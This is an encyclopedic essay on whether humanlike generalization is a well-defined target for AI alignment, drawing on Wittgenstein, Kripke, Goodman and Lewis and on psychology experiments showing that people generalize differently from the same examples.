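# Whether humanlike generalization is a well-defined target for AI systems

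## What it means to ask an AI to generalize like a human

Humanlike generalization is a proposed goal for artificial intelligence, in which a system responds to situations it has never met as people would. Some AI safety researchers want this because they expect AI systems to act with growing independence in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and a system that did roughly what a person would do seems safer than one that did something strange. But people disagree with one another, change their answers with the wording of the question, and make mistakes, and some situations are so new that nobody has responded to them. "Respond as people would" may therefore not be a definite standard that a system could meet or miss.

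### A green orange

Generalization is how a learner responds to cases other than the ones it learned from. Suppose a programmer trains an image classifier to tell oranges from avocados, using photographs in which all the oranges are orange and all the avocados green. The classifier does well on similar photographs, but then it is given a picture of an orange that has stayed green, as oranges in hot climates often do. This picture is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the cases the classifier has met before. At least two rules fit every training photograph. A rule based on colour would label the green orange an avocado, while a rule based on shape and skin would label it an orange. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit its experience equally well. A shopper would more likely look at the skin and call the fruit an orange. *Aligning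 Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two fruits to show how a classifier can come to rely on colour alone.

Every learner needs some kind of bias. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, statistical learners with no prior knowledge all generalize equally well when averaged over every possible distribution of cases. Examples alone therefore never determine how to treat a new case, so a learner must also rely on prior expectations. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's strong common-sense expectations about physical things and each other to evolution and experience. A machine with different expectations can agree with people on every familiar case and still disagree with them on the first unusual one.

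With fruit there is at least a way to find out who is right. Someone can cut it open.

### Who asks for it, and why

The main argument for humanlike generalization comes from Stuart Armstrong, who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences. Central to his argument is that values, unlike physical objects, can't be opened up and examined. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) and its accompanying posts, he argues that AI systems will have to make decisions in situations no human has encountered. For the systems to count as aligned, those decisions must be humanlike, so the systems must extend human values to new situations as humans do.

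The request is for humanlike rather than correct extension of values because, on this view, no observation shows which extension is correct. Science could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, the old doctrine of a special life force, because some concepts predict the world better than others. But an AI with the goal of avoiding human suffering cannot discard "suffering" as outdated if it comes to model the world in quite new terms. It has to carry the concept over, and Armstrong holds that even unlimited observation and computation would not determine how, since the step involves moral choices. If nothing outside people determines the right extension, the obvious standard is how people themselves would extend the concept.

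In the research programme that follows from this, an AI would recognize when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, identify which of its features bear on the decision, and then reach a decision and criticize it, with outside feedback. Armstrong plans benchmarks for each step. He expects that, with a good theory of generalization, researchers could test whether an AI generalizes human values at least as well as any human would, and to some extent prove that it does.

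The phrase "at least as well as a human" presupposes a scale from worse to better. Chess has such a scale, and one can rank players without asking how people play. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which attains what humans attain, from human-like intelligence, which works by comparable processes, and notes that a system may have one without the other. For values, the scale has to come from human judgment at some point. "At least as well as a human" then depends on "like a human", or perhaps on "like a human at their best", which is a different standard.

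Armstrong also claims that strong generalization is a uniquely human ability, which current language models lack and will probably not develop. Evidence from 2026 challenges this claim. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained on a varied enough vocabulary kept applying a learned rule after the experimenters reversed the word associations that accompanied it in training. However, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found that program-writing models did significantly worse as the syntax of the test problems moved away from the training data. The case for the goal does not depend on Armstrong's claim. If models already generalize strongly, Armstrong says, the work on values becomes more urgent.

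Ilievski and colleagues, whose survey grew out of a 2024 seminar of AI researchers and cognitive scientists, want machines and people to generalize alike for a more practical reason, because the two increasingly work together. If an AI identifies a tumour on a scan as one type and the doctor identifies it as another, they need a way to resolve the disagreement. Ilievski and colleagues think that for most teamwork, it is enough for the results to match human concepts. The process behind the results becomes important when they diverge.

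In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture called for systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." These systems would reproduce the steps of human thought, though not the neurons, and in doubtful cases they would fail in human ways instead of unpredictable ones. As a test, Conjecture proposed that replacing the humans in any scheme with emulations should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. Conjecture concedes in a footnote that human thinking is probably not unusually robust to situations far outside its experience. It saw a benefit in familiarity, because people know roughly where human thinking works acceptably and how badly it goes wrong when it does not.

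This is a good reason to want humanlike systems in situations where people have observed human thinking. Armstrong needs the human standard beyond those situations, where the footnote counts against it.

### The target as a formula

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) calls "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, meaning a word that carries several different meanings at once, and recommends that developers specify which they intend. One way to do this is to write out the target explicitly.

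Let *x* be a situation and *y* a response to it. Let M(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the AI gives response *y* in situation *x*. Let G be the reference population, the people whose responses serve as the standard, and let *c* be the elicitation conditions, that is, how one obtains a response: the wording, the time allowed, the information, the stakes, the chance to reflect. Then H(*y* | *x*, G, *c*) is the share of people in G who would give response *y* to *x* under *c*. The AI generalizes like a human if

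D( M(*y* | *x*), H(*y* | *x*, G, *c*) ) ≤ *e*, for every *x* in X,

where D is a measure of distance between two distributions, X is the range of situations that matter, and *e* is the largest distance one is prepared to accept.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) states nearly the same aim, to minimize the distance between a model's distribution of answers and the human one. It writes the human distribution as P(*y* | *x*), with no symbol for the population G or the conditions *c*. The omission matters little for survey data, because whoever ran the survey has already decided whom to ask and how. For an AI acting in the world, someone still has to choose the population and the conditions. A proposal that specifies only "humanlike generalization" leaves G, *c* and four other things open.

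*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class, since people differ by individual, culture, upbringing, education and available tools. Psychology offers limited help because most of its samples come from societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The choice of G also affects the score. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared human opinions with those of reward models, which grade answers during the training of other models, and found that the degree of match varied by demographic group. Even after G is chosen, H must be estimated from a sample. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a group with 15 survey respondents yields a less stable distribution than one with 350, and resamples the human answers a thousand times to see how much the measured distance changes. Conjecture's later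 summary, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), narrows the population by describing AI that emulates "trusted, human reasoning", but what this includes depends heavily on who does the trusting.

**Under what conditions.** People who call a vessel a cup may call it a bowl when they think of soup and a vase when they think of flowers. Ilievski and colleagues cite this old finding by the linguist William Labov as evidence that human categories depend on context. Without that context, the question "what do people call this?" has no answer. In the same survey, they note that human intentions are not always well-formed or static, and that the information an AI provides may influence them. This makes *c* a safety matter, because an AI that describes a new situation to the people it consults sets part of the conditions under which they respond, and so helps set the standard it is supposed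 to meet.

**How to combine people who differ.** Suppose a child runs into the road, and half of all drivers would swerve left and half right. Averaging their responses would steer the car straight at the child. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a work on agents that play video games, describes human-like behaviour as a set of overlapping and partly conflicting regions, in which imitating one person can contradict what another validly does. One remedy is a distributional target, such as the formula above, which has the model match the whole spread of human responses. This is stricter than matching an average. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers in business experiments, separates errors in the mean from errors in the spread, because a correction can fix the mean while the model still fails to reproduce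 human variety.

An AI that simulates a population should clearly match the spread of human responses, but this is an odd goal for an AI that acts. If 70 percent of people would refuse a certain order and 30 percent would obey it, an AI that matched them perfectly would obey three times in ten. Someone who wants an AI to do as people would do probably means something else, such as making the majority's choice, or any choice that a fair number of people would make. Whoever defines the target has to decide which of these they mean, because data on human responses can't settle it.

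Asking an AI to generalize like a human raises the question of over what range of situations, since novelty comes in degrees. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates these degrees with strings of letters. For a model trained on APPL, the string PALP has the same letters in a new order, while APPY includes a new letter. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the difficulty of finding truly out-of-distribution data for large models, which are trained on so much text, so its researchers trained a small model from scratch on stories without typing errors and then added the errors. *Beyond the Training Distribution* makes the stronger claim that nobody can measure how far out a new case lies without the training data. The boundary also moves when the training data changes. Armstrong warns about a well-known test in which a classifier mistakes any animal on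 a light background for a wolf, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow. Training on more pictures of wolves and dogs will fix the error, but the test cases will then no longer be out of distribution.

The safety argument also depends on whether a case is new to the machine, to people, or to both. The green orange is new to the classifier but familiar to any fruit seller, so we can ask one what it is. Armstrong's argument concerns cases that are new to everyone. Good results on cases people already know are evidence about these new cases only if people themselves generalize in some orderly way to unfamiliar cases.

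How closely a model matches the people in G depends partly on how the difference between their answers is measured. Suppose everyone in G answers 5 on a five-point scale of agreement, while one model always answers 4 and another always answers 1. Total variation distance is the smallest share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for both models, the worst possible score. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones, which is sensible for questionnaires, but it is less clear how to measure the distance between actions. Deciding whether refusing to help is nearer to helping badly or to calling the police requires a view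 of which mistakes are serious. Where answers are right or wrong, researchers can also use error consistency, which measures how often two responders are right and wrong on the same items, corrected for chance. This captures differences that accuracy misses, since two responders may each score 90 percent without ever missing the same question.

People do not fully agree with each other, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to match them exactly. The usual benchmark for a model's agreement with people is the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives an example in which people and models sorted passages by the solidarity or anti-solidarity they express.

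| Total variation distance | Detailed categories | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other humans | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Several models combined and humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Single models and humans | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Randomized baseline and humans | 0.75 | 0.59 |

At a tolerance *e* of 0.4 on the detailed categories, the humans themselves don't count as humanlike. At 0.5, the humans and the combined models pass, but no single model does. On the broad categories, at a tolerance of 0.2, the humans pass and every model fails. The combined models look nearly human on the detailed categories and clearly different on the broad ones, so the verdict depends on how finely one divides the possible responses as well as on *e*.

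### What "well-defined" could mean

None of this proves that the target is hopeless, since survey researchers routinely fill in all six quantities. The harder question is whether the completed formula describes something real, and "well-defined" has three senses here.

The target can be well-defined in three senses. It exists if there is a human response to *x* for the AI to match. It is single if human responses cluster enough for the AI to aim at them. It is checkable if somebody could find out whether the AI had matched them.

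Whether a human response exists, whether people agree on it, and whether it can be measured are separate questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* includes questions put to a panel of 100 people, such as "Besides books, name something people read." Anyone can check a model against the panel's responses, but no single answer is the human one. If a pollster asked a thousand people whether it is wrong to copy someone's mind into a computer and delete the copy an hour later, the results would also be percentages, even if most respondents had no view until they were asked and made one up on the spot. Clear poll results are therefore weak evidence that people already held a view. People may also agree on a response that can't be measured in time. Nearly everyone who came to live in some future arrangement of society might be appalled by it, but nobody could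 collect that response before an AI had to decide whether to bring the arrangement about.

A standard can be fuzzy in all these ways at the edges and still be useful, as the word "tall" is. Most situations are ordinary, and a system that handled only those as people do would be worth having. But the argument from unprecedented situations depends on applying the standard to edge cases, where it is fuzzy.

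### What people do, and what they would do on reflection

"Humanlike" can refer to a descriptive standard, based on what people do or judge, or an idealized one, based on what they would do or judge with better information and more reflection. An advantage of the descriptive standard is that researchers can observe what people do and judge. But it also includes human error. Ilievski and colleagues list stereotyping as a characteristic human way of overgeneralizing, and few people who ask for humanlike AI want it to copy that. The descriptive standard also requires a choice between what people do and what they judge best, because the two often differ.

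In the formula, idealizing means setting *c* to full information, ample time and no pressure. Using idealized rather than actual responses may remove some errors and disagreements, but nobody has ever responded under such conditions, so there are no actual responses to check an AI against. Joe Carlsmith's call for AIs that do "human-like philosophy" concerns idealized responses.

Finally, an AI can know how people would respond without being disposed to respond that way itself. Armstrong distinguishes an AI that knows which course humans would consider best from one that follows it. The formula applies to either, depending on what M stands for. If M is the AI's forecast of human answers, a small distance shows skill at prediction, which is as useful to a con artist as to a friend. If M is what the AI does when it has the power to act, a small distance is the goal of the safety proposals.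 Carlsmith has asked how far an AI's motivations could depart from human ones and still be safe, a question that arises only because an AI can know how humans would respond without being disposed to do the same. One cannot tell from a questionnaire score whether it measures the AI's forecast or its disposition to act. The human side, H, is the same in both cases, so if H is indefinite for some situation, neither the forecast nor the action has anything to match.

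## Whether past human practice settles the next case

The human response to a new situation could be definite before anyone has given it, if something about people already determines how their concepts apply there. For example, past judgments about which acts are cruel, or whatever led people to make them, might settle whether a new kind of act is cruel. The best-known philosophical argument against this idea uses examples from arithmetic, where the correct next step seems especially clear.

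### The pupil, the sum and the emerald

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write number series. Told "+2", the pupil correctly writes every second number in tests up to 1000. Beyond 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit what he did. Perhaps he naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000".

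The teacher can reply that she meant him to write 1002, though she probably did not think of that step when she gave the order, and she certainly did not think of every later one, such as the step from 100034 to 100036. Wittgenstein takes her claim that she already knew he should write 1002 to mean roughly that she would have said 1002 if someone had asked her.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the example into a challenge about one's own past. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives its definition:

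x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57; otherwise 5.

If you have always meant quus by "plus", you should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57, since 68 quus 57 is 5. All your earlier sums fit both addition and quus. Kripke calls the suggestion that you meant quus "absolutely wild", but asks which fact about you rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind, so if you still can't find such a fact, none exists. Recalling a more general instruction, such as "count both heaps together", does not help, because the sceptic can give "count" a deviant reading too. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions.

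Nelson Goodman had already found a similar puzzle in predictions about the world. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for an emerald first examined after the date. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in far more predictions. This appeals to past human practice, but it helps only if we already know that people meant green by "green", because their past uses of the word fit grue equally well.

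In all three examples, the record of past practice does not by itself favour either answer to the next case, and a small count shows why. Suppose a concept gives a yes or a no in each of 20 cases, and people have settled 15 of them. Each of the other five can go either way, so 2⁵ = 32 continuations fit everything people have said. The settled cases rule out most of the possibilities, since without them there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. But for any one of the open cases, 16 of the 32 remaining continuations give a yes and 16 give a no.

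Most of the 32 continuations may be as silly as quus, but sometimes two sensible continuations give different answers. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart stopped soon afterwards. "Dead" could have meant that the brain had stopped for good or that the heart had, and almost every past use fitted both. Then ventilators produced patients with a beating heart and no working brain, and the two meanings gave different answers about whether these patients were dead.

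### What a person would say

An obvious reply to the sceptic is that you would have said 125 if anyone had asked. On this view, a person's dispositions, or what they would do in various circumstances, fix what they mean. Dispositions may seem to be enough for an AI that should respond as people would.

One difficulty is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them to the end, and a sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have dispositions that cover situations they will never be in. A glass would be fragile on Alpha Centauri too, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person would need a far larger brain to add the enormous numbers. With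 such a brain the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we do not conclude from this that the person has the potential to become world champion.

Boghossian's objection applies to sums too long for people to read, where nobody needs an AI to match people, but it also applies to situations that people could understand only after years of new science or after growing up in a very different society. An answer is weaker evidence about people as they are now if they would have to change a great deal to give it.

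People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fix what Smith means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer for Smith, and Smith never makes a mistake. Jared Warren has tried to repair the theory by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted. In the formula for humanlike generalization, this restricts the elicitation conditions *c*. Critics answer that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might still mean some other function and be computing it wrongly. To rule this out, the definition of normal conditions would have to include that the person means addition, which is what the theory set out to explain.

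How much this matters depends on which standard the AI has to meet. Kripke objected that dispositions show only what a person will answer, not what the person *should* answer given what he or she meant. This objection matters little under a descriptive standard. If Smith is the reference population, a humanlike AI says 28, and the sceptic never denied that Smith would say it. An idealized standard needs a way to distinguish Smith's errors from what Smith meant, which is much harder with values than with sums, as later evidence on evolved drives will show.

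### What the community accepts

Kripke's own answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is a "sceptical solution". Under it, no fact about Jones alone makes it true that Jones means plus, but other people may say that he does when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and when even his mistakes resemble theirs. This practice is useful because someone buying five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do.

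People largely agree on how to follow the rules of arithmetic. Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and that communication requires people to agree in judgments as well as definitions. But he also asks who is right when two people react differently to the same order and training, and he does not answer.

Agreement with the community can't fully answer the sceptic, because the community has also added only finitely many numbers. One can define a version of quus that matches plus up to the largest of these and differs just above it. Wright (1984) accepts that the community ultimately does no better than the lone speaker as far as objective meaning goes. Boghossian also objects that "agree with the community in enough cases" is itself a rule that people could continue in more than one way.

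When a situation is new, the community has not judged it, so there is no verdict to agree with. When ventilators first kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had died, past agreement about who was dead did not cover these patients. George Wilson reads Kripke's Wittgenstein as holding that what people mean by an expression is settled only over time. If so, the doctors and lawmakers who later ruled on these patients were partly deciding what "dead" means, and anyone who had to act before those rulings had no communal answer to match.

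One could say that the standard is what the community *would* decide. The standard then depends on dispositions again, but on those of many people rather than a single speaker, so the dispositions must also agree.

John McDowell thinks the puzzle arises only if we mistakenly suppose that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it, as though they were observing their own practice from outside. In his view, someone who has learned to count in twos simply knows that 1002 comes after 1000. That may well be right about counting, and it fits Wittgenstein's remark that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an *interpretation*". It helps less with the ventilator case, because two doctors who had both mastered the word "dead" could find different answers obvious.

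### Whether the world picks the continuation

The missing fact may lie outside past human practice. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argues that what a word refers to depends partly on the thing referred to. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really are alike, and natural properties are easier to refer to. The same holds for objects. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. When people say "Bruce", they mean the cat, because the cat has a real boundary where the density and chemistry of the matter suddenly change.

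Lewis needs such a restriction because he accepts so many properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he holds that for every set of actual and possible objects there is a property of belonging to that set. All 32 continuations in the count would therefore correspond to real properties, and only their naturalness could rank them. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than quadding, which Lewis calls "worse by a disjunction" because someone who quadds does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. People can still refer to grue, as Lewis does, but other things being equal, it is the worse interpretation of what they say.

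Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both colours and mathematical functions. Also, if naturalness fixes the right continuation, human responses are only evidence of it, and people may get it wrong. Many people once called whales fish, although whales have much more in common with cows than with cod. An AI that followed the natural boundary would have disagreed with those people and classed whales as mammals. Lewis's proposal, if it works, therefore supports correct generalization as the target, rather than humanlike generalization. Armstrong wants the human standard because he thinks that, for values, no fact about the correct generalization is available.

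Naturalness also comes in degrees, and Lewis expects it to trade off against how people use a word. It easily rules out quus. But permanent loss of brain function and permanent loss of heartbeat are both fairly natural biological conditions, and neither is more disjunctive than the other, so naturalness doesn't easily decide between them.

### A shared inductive bias

A fourth answer keeps Lewis's ranking but puts it in people's heads, as an inductive bias. If people all share one, they will tend to go on in the same way. The mathematics of learning from evidence makes this precise. Let *A* and *B* be two continuations and *E* the examples a person has seen. By Bayes' theorem,

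P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The fraction on the left is the odds between the continuations after the examples, and the last fraction is the odds before them, which express the learner's bias. If *A* is plus, *B* is quus and the examples are sums of numbers below 57, both continuations predict the same answers, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A child who starts out finding plus a million times more plausible than quus will still do so after ten thousand such sums.

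So two people who share a bias and have seen the same examples will agree about a new case even if nobody has discussed it. Their agreement gives a descriptive standard something to match where the communal answer provided nothing. Two people with opposite biases could study the same examples indefinitely and still disagree about the cases those examples leave open.

Wittgenstein's example of such a difference is a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist, whereas most people look from the wrist towards the fingertip and beyond. It would be hard to correct this person by pointing. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, takes such reactions to be more basic than rules. A baby can learn to clap in response to an adult's clapping before it has any concept of clapping, and a child can continue a row of dots and dashes without being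 able to state the pattern. In Ginsborg's view, a child who writes 1002 after 1000 can see that it fits what came before without having the rule "add two" in mind, so the sceptic's question about which rule the child was following does not undermine the child's confidence.

Kripke considered a related suggestion, that you meant plus because plus is the simpler hypothesis. He and Wright rejected it because people know what they mean without looking for the simplest explanation of their past behaviour. This is a fair objection to simplicity as an account of self-knowledge. But a shared preference for simple continuations could still explain why people give the same answers, because a bias can guide people who have never thought about it.

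The weak point is the assumption that the bias is shared. Suppose that two people both find quus-like readings of "dead" absurd, but one finds the brain reading somewhat more plausible than the heart reading and the other finds it somewhat less so. They will agree about every corpse they see, and nobody will notice the difference until they consider a patient on a ventilator whose heart still beats but whose brain has permanently stopped working. Agreement on ordinary cases shows that people share the strong preferences that rule out absurd continuations, but it is much weaker evidence that they share the weak preferences that decide between sensible ones. Even people with identical biases might disagree if they had learned the concept from different examples.

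The remaining question is an ordinary empirical one about how people behave, and researchers can study it by giving people unfamiliar cases. People's biases could still diverge in some grue-like way tomorrow, but so could the boiling point of water.

### Rules for machines

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) apply Wittgenstein's argument to attempts to program morality into machines. They hold that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so a clever machine may find a valid reading of its instructions that people would hate. A machine told to make people happy, for example, might paralyse their faces into smiles. Giving it a stricter definition of happiness only adds another rule for it to interpret. They argue that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world.

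According to Badea and Artus, people use values outside the rules to decide how to apply the rules. American football players once invented the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and dull, and the authorities banned it. Badea and Artus point out that people may not know what they value in a game until a new tactic threatens it. They propose giving machines values as well as rules, including values that depend on human reactions, such as being trusted by a particular person.

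The flying wedge poses a different problem from quus. Everyone could agree that the rules allowed the wedge, and the rules had to change because people discovered that a clear rule did not serve its purpose. The example still shows something about human agreement, since people who had never considered such a tactic came to a common view once they saw it. But a machine that aims to be trusted can learn whether it has succeeded only after people react, and if their reactions differ, it has to choose whose trust to seek.

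Other philosophers who apply Wittgenstein to AI trace agreement between people to shared psychology, social groups and culture. They recommend showing a machine how many different kinds of people carry out the same command in many contexts, but concede that these examples won't settle what to do in a context nobody foresaw. For example, a player in a chess tournament with one minute per move might knock over some pieces and put them back, when nobody has decided whether the time this takes counts towards the minute. The organizers can add a rule afterwards, but it will have gaps too. These philosophers are reassured that people with similar training tend to improvise in similar ways. If that tendency is strong enough, a machine has a human response to aim at even in a new context.

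### What the argument leaves standing

None of this makes 68 + 57 doubtful. Wittgenstein allows us to say that the order "add 3" completely determines every step, for people whose training leads them all to take the same step at the same point. He contrasts them with people who react to the order with perfect certainty, but each in a different way. An observer who questioned only one member of the second group would not notice the disagreement.

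Wittgenstein also distinguishes a formula such as y = x², which gives one value of y for each x, from y ≠ x², which does not. Many human concepts probably determine a single answer in familiar situations, as the first formula does, but not in some unfamiliar ones. In ordinary cases, people's shared reactions settle the continuation well enough for an AI to match it, whatever one concludes about the nature of meaning. Anyone who claims that there is a single human continuation outside those cases has to show that people would converge on it, and a long record of agreement about corpses or small sums does not show this.

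## How far individuals agree on unfamiliar inputs

Psychologists study how far people share an inductive bias by teaching them something from a few examples, then testing them on cases the examples don't settle. On some tests nearly everyone gives the same answer, so an AI has a definite target to match. On many others, people split into groups that generalize differently from the same examples.

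### Rules and resemblance

A learner can decide whether a new case belongs to a category by following a rule, which uses a feature that determines membership and ignores everything else, or by judging the case's overall similarity to remembered examples. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) describes a test that separates rule learners from similarity learners, whether they are people or machines.

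Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. The green circle matches the dax in colour and the fep in shape, so the answer shows only which feature the learner favours. If the learner also sees a purple diamond called a fep, shape no longer predicts the name, and a rule learner goes by colour and answers dax. A similarity learner is as undecided as before, because the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

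For comparison, other learners see only the green diamond and the purple diamond. In that case, learners that follow a rule and learners that rely on similarity should both call the green circle a dax, because it shares only its colour with the green diamond and nothing with the purple one. If a learner answers dax less often when it has also seen the purple circle, the size of the drop measures how much it relies on similarity. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks rely on similarity a good deal. Citing earlier research, they write that people typically follow the rule.

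Individuals vary a lot around the typical response. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave 96 people recruited online several tasks of this kind and classified each person separately. In one task, participants predicted how much "Beros" a Martian organism would release after absorbing a given amount of "Zebon". Training amounts ran from 80 to 120, and the correct answers formed a V, falling from about 53 to about 10 and rising again. Participants then made predictions without feedback for amounts as low as 50 and as high as 150.

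For 140 units of Zebon, someone who extends the V answers about 98. The training examples also fit a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units equally well, and someone who continues the zigzag answers about 10. Someone who keeps to the outputs seen in training answers no more than about 54. Of the 71 people who had learned the examples well enough to be included, 16 extended the V and 12 continued the zigzag. Herzog and Goldwater classified the other 43 as similarity learners.

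The 12 people with the zigzag are a mild real-life version of Wittgenstein's pupil. Only 28 people found any rule, so 12 is a substantial number.

People also disagreed on the other tasks. In one, participants learned that made-up words named animals if they ended in *k*, such as "lonsink", and plants if they ended in *t*. They then had to classify "lonsint", which names a plant by the rule but looks like the familiar animal word "lonsink".

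| Task | Rule learners | Similarity learners |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Beros from Zebon | 28 | 43 |
| Classifying pairs of shapes | 36 | 46 |
| Classifying made-up words | 20 | 60 |
| Predicting allergic reactions to combined foods | 32 | 54 |

Similarity learners are the majority in all four tasks, but they were a minority in *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*. In that study, people learned to expect an unpleasant event after some stimuli and then rated new ones of different sizes. Judging by their questionnaires, 59 followed a linear rule, under which larger stimuli meant more danger, while 33 went by similarity and 7 had no rule.

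Some of these splits reflect whether people managed to find a rule, not whether they were inclined to look for one. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 of their participants how they had approached the shapes, 17 said they had looked for a rule and failed to find one. Still, the differences between people were not just noise, because someone who found the rule in one task was somewhat more likely to find it in another. Correlations between the Zebon, shape and word tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, although the allergy task fitted this pattern poorly. Rule learners also had no better working memory than similarity learners, so working memory alone does not explain the split.

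The same person may also generalize differently at different times. Herzog and Goldwater note that simple instructions can apparently switch people from one strategy to the other. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* found that people switched within a single test, depending on whether their rule had applied on the previous trial. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) asked whether people generalize from summaries of their experience or from separate memories that they combine when needed. They largely agreed that people probably do both, and other things besides. An AI that generalized by one fixed method would therefore differ from people in that respect.

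### Lines through points

Scatterplots are a more familiar open case, and people don't have to remember the examples. In *Function estimation*, Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) gave 177 psychology students 24 plots of noisy data and asked them to draw the function they believed had produced the points. Some students drew smooth curves that followed the overall trend, while others drew lines that rose and fell with almost every point.

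How much the students differed depended on the plot. In one plot, 24 points from a noisy quadratic curve appeared in a small area at the centre of the graph, and a clustering algorithm put 176 of the 177 drawings in a single group. In another, 24 points from a noisy straight line filled the whole graph, and the largest group contained 68 drawings and the next largest 59, although some of the groups the algorithm finds look much alike. So the same people doing the same task can agree on a single continuation for one plot but not for another.

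Students who drew wiggly lines on one plot tended to do so on others, but only weakly. The average correlation between plots was 0.21 to 0.23, so a student's habit on one plot accounted for about 5 percent of the variation on another.

People do share some tendencies. *The Human Kernel* (2015) found that people favour smoother or simpler functions than even statistical models that penalize complexity too heavily. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports that people tend to guess too low when they extend a straight line beyond the data, and that they lean towards lines through zero. Little and colleagues found that students followed individual points more closely when a plot had 6 points than when it had 24, even though 6 points give less reason to draw a complicated line.

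An AI could copy all of these tendencies, and one that lacked them would be noticeably unlike people. But the tendencies only narrow the range of answers. The students presumably shared them and still disagreed about the noisy straight line. Some of the tendencies are also mistakes, so agreement among people doesn't show that their answer is good.

### Making a new example

People differ more visibly when they produce a new case than when they judge one. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, invented a family of "alien figures" built from odd geometric pieces. In their first experiment, participants saw up to six figures with the same name and decided whether other figures should share it. They largely agreed that rotating a figure does not change what it is, even when several examples in a row had the same orientation, a possible hint that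 orientation mattered.

In a second experiment, 130 people saw similar sets of examples and built another figure of the same kind on screen. Over the 31 sets, 42 people only copied examples, while 88 made figures of their own. Asking for something new made no difference. People who were asked made new figures 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for people who were not.

The 88 inventors took several approaches. Some took the pieces apart and rearranged them into something more complex. Some roughly kept the pattern but swapped the roles of its parts, so after seeing examples with two varying pieces and one fixed piece, they made a figure with two fixed pieces and one varying piece. Many completed a set. If three examples each used a different piece twice, they made a figure that used the fourth available piece twice.

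People asked to make another figure often used a piece missing from the examples. In the first experiment, however, people asked whether a figure was another example were less willing to accept it if it used such a piece, even when it fitted the pattern. An AI that learned the human standard from yes-or-no judgments would therefore poorly reflect what people do when they make something themselves.

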